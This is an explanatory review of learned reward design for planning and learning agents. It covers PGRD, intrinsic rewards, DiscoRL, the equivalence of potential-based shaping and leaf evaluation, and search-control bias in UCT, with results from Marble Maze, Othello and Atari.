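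Sorg calls this transfer a conjecture. His evidence is that similar rewards worked in the Dark Room and Windy worlds, but he did not test how well a policy carried over there. The theorem adds little support, since the reward it constructs contains the model $\hat T$. If the agent's model changes, that reward no longer produces the intended scores, and there is no particular reason to expect it to produce good behavior. The rewards most likely to transfer are compact ones based on eating or model error, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that those can produce every policy.

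The dissertation also doesn't count the resources needed to find the reward function or to compute the reward. Sorg acknowledges that a designer could in principle move all of the agent's computation into its reward function.

### From hand-made features to neural networks

PGRD still required a person to design the features. *Deep Learning for Reward Design to Improve Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Guo, Singh and colleagues, 2016) replaced them with a neural network that takes the last four screen images of an Atari game and outputs a bonus for each action. The agent's reward is this bonus plus $R_O$, the change in score. The agent plans with UCT, which samples possible trajectories instead of building a full tree. The original PGRD update produced gradient estimates so noisy that the network's weights could diverge, so Guo and colleagues subtracted the running average of $R_O$ from each reward.

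After up to 5,000 training games, the bonus significantly improved the score in 18 of 25 games. In Q\*Bert, the average score rose from 2,706 to 47,599. The player can fall off a pyramid, but the score doesn't change during the fall, and the life is lost only many steps later. The network had learned to penalize the move that leads off the edge.

Computing the bonus raised the time per decision from 200 to 300 milliseconds. Guo and colleagues therefore also gave UCT with $R_O$ about the same extra time, either to look twice as far ahead or to sample twice as many trajectories. The learned bonus still beat the better of these two in 15 of the 18 games. This comparison excludes training time.

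All of these agents plan, and only their reward is learned. In *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018), Zheng, Oh and Singh extended the idea to agents that learn a policy. Two updates alternate. The policy's parameters $w$ move to raise the sum of $R_O$ and a learned reward with parameters $\eta$. Then $\eta$ moves to raise the return under $R_O$ alone, by the chain rule

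$$\nabla_\eta J=\nabla_{w'}J\;\nabla_\eta w',$$

where $J$ is that return and $w'$ is the policy after its update. The second factor measures how a change in the reward would have altered what the policy just learned.

The learned reward improved results in all 15 Atari games they tried, by more than 10% in nine, on a scale based on human scores. However, they plotted the best results from a search over two extra settings, while the ordinary learner kept its defaults. They also tested five simulated robots, delivering $R_O$ only every 20 steps and without tuning for each robot. The learned reward improved results on four and worsened them on Ant, a four-legged walker.

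The 2020 work by Zheng, Oh and their co-authors comes closest to testing Sorg's conjecture. When the effects of the actions changed, their learned rewards worked better than trained policies did. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the reward depending on where the agent ended up, not on which action took it there. On the unchanged task, a pretrained policy called RL² did better than the learned reward because it could navigate from the start, while an agent learning from the reward began with random behavior. These results support both halves of Sorg's comparison, though they come from small grid worlds and agents that learn rather than plan.

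### Learned rewards and learned algorithms in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now often describe this kind of method as bi-level optimization, in which an inner level trains the agent on one reward and an outer level adjusts that reward according to the true return. The survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes PGRD among these methods. It also describes a successor that uses a second learning agent to watch the first and give it frequent rewards. Other work studies how to do the two-level calculation efficiently, including *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which applies the calculation to fine-tuning language models.

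An agent can also use extra rewards without learning them. *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) starts from several given rewards and trains an exploratory policy on each. It then measures how well those policies do on the task's own reward and uses the resulting gradients to update a main policy. This avoids the search for a reward, but the designer has to supply useful ones.

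Singh and several of his co-authors have moved from learning the reward to learning the whole update rule, which determines how an agent changes in response to experience. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Oh, Hessel and colleagues trained such a rule only on toy environments and found that it also worked to some extent on Atari games. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) describe a much larger version, DiscoRL, in *disco rl*, the project page for an article in *Nature*.

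In DiscoRL, a neural network uses an agent's rewards and predictions to determine how the agent's policy and predictions should change. Many agents learn with the same network in different environments, and their performance provides a gradient for improving it. This resembles PGRD's outer loop, except that DiscoRL changes the learning rule instead of the environment's reward, which is an input to the rule. A rule trained on 57 Atari games worked without further adjustment in new environments with very different observations and actions. DiscoRL matched or outperformed the best existing algorithms on several hard benchmarks, and it improved as the training environments became more numerous and varied.

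That reliance on many environments is a practical limit, since people designed all 103 games used for the released version. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) tried to train a rule on 16 randomly generated neural environments instead. It is still unclear whether longer training would make the result competitive.

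## Changing the reward compared with scoring leaf states or planning deeper

A planner with limited depth ignores everything beyond the last states it considers, the leaves of its planning tree. A designer can make up for this by changing the planner's reward, letting it plan deeper, or adding to each leaf an estimate of the return still to come. Claude Shannon described such estimates, now known as leaf-evaluation heuristics, in a 1950 article on programming a computer to play chess.

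If $L(s)$ is the estimate for state $s$, the planner starts its recursion from $L(s)$ at the leaves instead of from 0. A path of $H$ steps then has the return

$$U_{R_O}(h)+\gamma^H L(s_H),$$

where $U_{R_O}(h)$ is the discounted sum of the designer's reward along the path and $s_H$ is the leaf.

### Leaf values and shaping rewards are equivalent

Potential-based shaping looks quite different, because it changes the reward at every step:

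$$R_L(s,a,s')=R_O(s,a,s')+\gamma L(s')-L(s).$$

It grew out of a problem with simpler bonuses. Sorg describes a simulated bicycle that earned a bonus for riding toward its goal but no penalty for riding away, so it rode in circles. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that a bonus of the form above leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The agent loses on leaving a state what it gained on entering, so circling earns next to nothing. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, no other kind of bonus on single steps guarantees an unchanged optimal policy, a result that *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* restates.

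Sorg and colleagues showed that shaping with $L$ and evaluating leaves with $L$ come to the same thing. Adding up the shaped rewards along a path gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\big[R_O(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})+\gamma L(s_{t+1})-L(s_t)\big]=U_{R_O}(h)+\gamma^H L(s_H)-L(s_0).$$

The term for each state between the first and the last appears twice with the same discount, once added and once subtracted, so only the terms for the first and last states remain.

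For example, take $\gamma=0.9$ and a path of two steps on which $R_O$ is zero, through states with $L=2$, 5 and 10. With leaf evaluation, the return is $0.81\times10=8.1$. With shaping, the first step earns $0.9\times5-2=2.5$ and the second earns $0.9\times10-5=4$, discounted to 3.6, so the return is 6.1. The difference is 2, the value of $L$ in the start state. Every plan the agent compares begins in that state, so the difference doesn't change which plan has the highest return. An approximate planner's choice might in principle still depend on such a constant, but this is not the case for the three planners that Sorg, Singh and Lewis studied.

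The term $\gamma^H L(s_H)$ is a problem for anyone who wants shaping to preserve the optimal policy. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) describes it as a bias because, with a finite horizon, the shaped return depends on the agent's final state. A shallow planner benefits from shaping only through this dependence.

Shaping can change how a limited agent behaves during training, even when it preserves the optimal policy. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, used PPO, a common policy-gradient method, to train agents to cross a 9-by-9 grid through the one gap in a line of lava. The agents saw only a small area around them. When $L$ was based on the shortest path to the goal, the agents learned faster than without shaping. When it was based on straight-line distance, they learned no faster, and more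 than twice as many died in the lava early in training.

The deaths occur because stepping into lava earns a bonus of $-L(s)$. This bonus is positive because $L$ is negative everywhere except in final states, where it must be 0. Halfway to the goal the bonus is about 0.5, while the best step toward the goal earns about 0.12. Over a whole episode the shaping rewards add up to the same amount whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so dying is never the better policy, but an agent that has barely started learning can still be drawn to it.

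### What a general reward can express

Sorg and colleagues used two paths to show that an unrestricted reward can create preferences that no leaf value can. Both paths start in $s_1$, use the same two actions and end in $s_3$, but one passes through $s_2$ and the other through $s_4$. Suppose $R_O$ is zero on both. With leaf evaluation, both paths have the return $\gamma^2L(s_3)$ for any $L$. An unrestricted reward can give −1 for entering $s_4$, which makes the agent prefer the path through $s_2$.

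So a reward can reproduce the effect of any leaf-evaluation heuristic, but some rewards have no equivalent heuristic. A designer who can choose any reward therefore gains nothing by also choosing leaf values. Whether the extra freedom of choosing rewards instead of leaf values is useful depends on the errors the planner makes.

When a planner builds the complete tree to its limited depth with a correct transition model, the only source of error is that it stops too early. If $L$ is the true optimal value $V^*$, the recursion gives the exact value of every action, and no reward can improve on that. But this requires the designer to know $V^*$, and an agent that knew $V^*$ could act optimally by planning one step ahead.

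Complete trees are impractical when an action can lead to many states. Sparse Sampling, which Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng proposed in 1999, draws only $C$ next states at random for each action. This makes the action values noisy, and also too high on average, because the planner takes the maximum of noisy estimates. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, but sampling makes each estimate independently come out as 1 or −1 with equal probability. The larger estimate is 1 three times in four, so on average the planner values the state at 0.5. These errors arise at every level of the tree and accumulate with depth, even if the leaf values are correct.

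The sampled tree still grows exponentially with depth. UCT avoids this by simulating $N$ separate trajectories of length $H$ from the current state. At depth $d$ of a trajectory it picks the action with the highest

$$Q(s,a,d)+c\sqrt{\frac{\log n(s,d)}{n(s,a,d)}},$$

where $Q$ is the average return so far after taking that action there, and the $n$'s count earlier visits. The second term favors actions that UCT has rarely tried, and the constant $c$ sets how strongly.

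UCT averages the returns of all the trajectories it has tried, including early ones that often follow poor actions. Suppose a move leads to a junction where one turn reaches the goal, worth 1, and the other reaches a pit, worth 0. The move is worth 1, since the agent can choose the right turn. But if two of the first four trajectories reach the goal and two reach the pit, UCT values the move at 0.5, even though both end states have the correct values. Sorg and colleagues call this search-control bias. Raising the leaf value of the goal would raise the estimate for this move, but also for every other path to the goal. A general reward can instead add a bonus for entering the junction, which counts in every trajectory that passes through it. Under potential-based shaping, the agent would lose that bonus at the next step.

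### Extending PGRD to sampling planners

To use PGRD with a sampling planner, the agent must compute how the planner's action values change with the reward weights $\theta$. This is straightforward for Sparse Sampling because the planner can draw the whole tree before it uses any reward, so the reward doesn't affect which states are in it. Sorg, Singh and Lewis therefore treat the random drawing of the tree as a property of the environment. They compute the gradient on the drawn tree as they did for full planning, averaging over the $C$ sampled states, and the earlier convergence result still applies.

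For UCT, the gradient of an action's value is an average over the $n(s,a)$ trajectories that begin with that action:

$$\nabla_\theta Q(s,a)=\frac{1}{n(s,a)}\sum_{i}\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^k\,\nabla_\theta R(s^i_k,a^i_k,s^i_{k+1}).$$

The agent can compute the gradient while it simulates the trajectories. The reward also influences which actions UCT tries, but the gradient formula ignores this. Sorg, Singh and Lewis justify the omission on the grounds that, with unlimited trajectories, UCT's values approach those of full planning regardless of which actions it tried first. Their experiments used 100 trajectories per decision, so the gradient is approximate, and they don't prove that this version of the method converges.

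### Marble Maze

The first test was Marble Maze, a 5-by-5 grid with 8 pits and the start and goal in opposite corners. $R_O$ is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, and both the goal and the pits send the agent back to the start. Each move has a 20% chance of going sideways instead of in the chosen direction. Every trial used a new random maze, and the agent learned its transition model as it went.

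Sorg and colleagues used PGRD to learn either a general reward, with one number for each combination of state, action and next state, or leaf values, with one number for each state. They also tried leaf values learned by SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that estimates the value function, and leaf values taken from the exact $V^*$.

With Sparse Sampling and $C=2$, averaged over 100 trials, agents using the general rewards behaved almost optimally at every depth from 1 to 4 and always did better than agents using learned leaf values. Planning deeper helped an agent that used only $R_O$, but it made leaf values less effective. Even with the exact $V^*$ as its leaf values, an agent did better at depth 1 than at depth 3.

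For UCT, Sorg, Singh and Lewis made all moves reliable, so that any advantage had to come from search-control bias rather than sampling noise. Over 50 trials, the general rewards again came close to the optimum at every depth tested, from 1 to 15, while leaf values did better at depth 5 than at depth 15. At depth 5, the leaf values that PGRD learned also beat the exact $V^*$. PGRD had fitted them to this planner's mistakes, whereas $V^*$ is the value of behaving optimally from the leaf onward and doesn't account for errors higher in the tree.

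Besides depending on the path, the general rewards had the advantage of a much larger table. A separate reward for every state and action is nearly a policy, which may partly explain why planning depth made so little difference.

Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, later found an extreme form of the problem with depth. They proved that UCT can choose worse moves the more it searches, even when its leaf values are perfect. Their proof concerns artificial two-player games in which every position is a win or a loss and every wrong move is fatal. Far down the tree, the share of winning positions is nearly the same after a good first move as after a bad one, so averaging over many positions hides the difference. The proof requires an exploration constant of about 330 for a search of 100 positions, whereas Sorg and colleagues set $c=1$. But Nguyen and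 Ramanujan's experiments also point to this behavior in a range of such games.

### Othello

In his dissertation, Sorg added a test on Othello, a board game with about $10^{28}$ possible positions, far too many to compute $V^*$. The learning agent played black against a fixed white opponent that used $R_O$, which is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. Both planned with UCT, to the same depth and with 100 trajectories.

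This time both methods had the same 64 features, one per square. Each feature was +1 for a black piece, −1 for a white piece and 0 for an empty square. The general reward adds a weighted sum of these features for every position along the path. The shaping reward also subtracts the previous position's sum, so only the last position counts. Sorg compared PGRD's general reward with three sets of leaf values, which came from PGRD, SARSA, and a million games of self-play by an agent that didn't plan.

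At depth 2, the general reward had no advantage, because the trajectories were so short that dependence on the path hardly mattered. At depth 16, it clearly beat all three sets of leaf values. Scores at different depths aren't directly comparable because the opponent's depth changed too, so Sorg also had the depth-16 agent play the depth-2 opponent. It averaged 0.94 per game, against 0.88 for the depth-2 agent with self-play leaf values. The 0.06 gap doesn't measure the effect of the reward alone, because the depth-16 agent also planned 14 moves deeper.

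At depth 32, the best general reward and the best leaf values did not differ significantly. The general reward was ahead at the end of training, but only because the leaf values from SARSA had deteriorated after about 15,000 games. Sorg suspected that 100 trajectories are too few at this depth for either method to correct the errors. He expected the difference to return with more trajectories or richer features, but did not test this.

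### What later game programs did

The most successful game programs of the following years relied on leaf values. AlphaGo combined tree search with a neural network that estimates the value of each new position, and it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016 (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026). *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the approach to other games with AlphaZero. AlphaZero's network learns from self-play to predict the result of the game from a position, and *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) notes that this prediction can serve as an evaluation function. AlphaZero played 100 chess games against Stockfish, then a leading program, which evaluated leaves using features that people had chosen. AlphaZero lost none of them, although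 it examined 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million.

These programs deal with search-control bias in other ways. Sorg's UCT continued each trajectory to a fixed depth and applied the leaf value there. AlphaZero stops at the first position that isn't yet in its tree and evaluates it at once. Its network also gives each move a prior probability $P(s,a)$, and the search picks the move with the highest

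$$Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)},$$

where $N$ counts visits. It therefore spends few simulations on moves that look bad from the start, and fewer poor trajectories enter the averages. AlphaZero also gained more from additional thinking time than Stockfish did, so leaf values need not lose their worth as a search grows. Silver and colleagues did not try a learned reward, and it is unknown whether one would have improved AlphaZero.

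Outside games, some designers have dropped the potential-based form. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) rewards language-model agents for progress on long tasks such as navigating websites. It gives up the guarantee that comes with the potential-based form because the right potential is unknown in such large environments and because frequent feedback makes learning easier.

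### When the search for a reward pays for itself

A better reward is of little use if finding it takes more computation than planning deeper would. Sorg left that comparison to future work. Deeper planning is a strong alternative to changing the reward. In the equal-time comparison by Guo and colleagues, planning deeper or sampling more with $R_O$ beat the learned bonus in 10 of 25 Atari games. In Asterix, doubling the depth gave an average score of 99,728, compared with 60,353 for the bonus.

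Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Strong Mitigation*, a paper with Sorg among its authors, separated two claims. Weak mitigation means that some reward makes the agent do better than $R_O$ does, however hard that reward is to find. Strong mitigation means that the search is worth its cost. Let $A(\theta)$ be an agent whose settings $\theta$, such as its planning depth, determine how much computation it uses, and let $CA(\theta)$ be the same agent with a component $C$ that learns its reward. With a budget of $\tau$, strong mitigation holds if

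$$\max_{\theta:\ \mathrm{cost}(CA(\theta))\le\tau}\mathbb E[U_{R_O}]\;>\;\max_{\theta:\ \mathrm{cost}(A(\theta))\le\tau}\mathbb E[U_{R_O}].$$

The agent that learns its reward has to pay for the learning out of the same budget, usually by planning less.

Their design nests one learner inside another. At each step, a critic receives the observation and $R_O$ and chooses a reward function. An actor plans with that reward and acts, and the critic uses the resulting $R_O$ to improve its next choices. PGRD can serve as the critic. For a short list of candidate rewards, Bratman and colleagues used the AtEase algorithm, which keeps each reward long enough for its effect to appear. A third critic used Q-learning to choose a different reward for each state.

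They measured the budget as processor time per decision. The conventional agent spent all of it on planning with $R_O$.

| World and planner | When the agent with a critic did better |
|---|---|
| Small corridor world, full planning | Below about 0.22 ms per decision |
| Larger corridor world with pits, UCT, model given | Below about 8 ms |
| The same, model learned | At all settings tested |
| Corridors with dark rooms, UCT, wrong model given | Below about 2 ms |
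| The same, wrong model learned | At all settings tested |
| Taxi, sampled planning, model given | Below about 4 ms, with the Q-learning critic |

In the small corridor world, the actor could plan between 3 and 11 steps ahead. With more than 0.22 ms of computing time, the conventional agent had enough time to plan deeply and outperform the agent with a critic, and at depth 11 it acted optimally. When the actor had to learn its model, the critic's rewards also encouraged exploration, so the agent learned the model faster. The conventional agent explored only by acting at random one time in ten, and a better exploration method might have narrowed the gap.

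In the Taxi world, the agent has to collect a passenger and deliver them to the right place. AtEase did poorly there because no single reward on its list was much use throughout the task. The Q-learning critic succeeded by switching between rewards, in effect setting the actor one subgoal after another. But it did poorly when the actor had to learn its model, possibly because the actor's behavior kept changing while the critic was learning from it.

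A PGRD critic learned over 30,000 games of Othello against a fixed opponent, on both a 6-by-6 board and the standard 8-by-8 board. The critic nearly doubled the time per decision for an actor that sampled 500 trajectories of depth 25. With equal time per decision, the agent with a critic still won more often, because it did better with fewer and shorter trajectories than the conventional agent did with more and longer ones.

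The budget in these experiments doesn't count the designer's work, such as choosing the features and the critic's settings. In the small corridor world, one feature gave the critic the distance to the food, which the conventional agent could not use. The conventional agents also had no leaf values. Bratman and colleagues mention that one way a learned reward can help UCT is by improving evaluation at the end of trajectories, which a leaf-evaluation heuristic could also do. Their results show that learning a reward can be a better use of limited time than planning deeper with $R_O$, but not whether it is better than learning leaf values.
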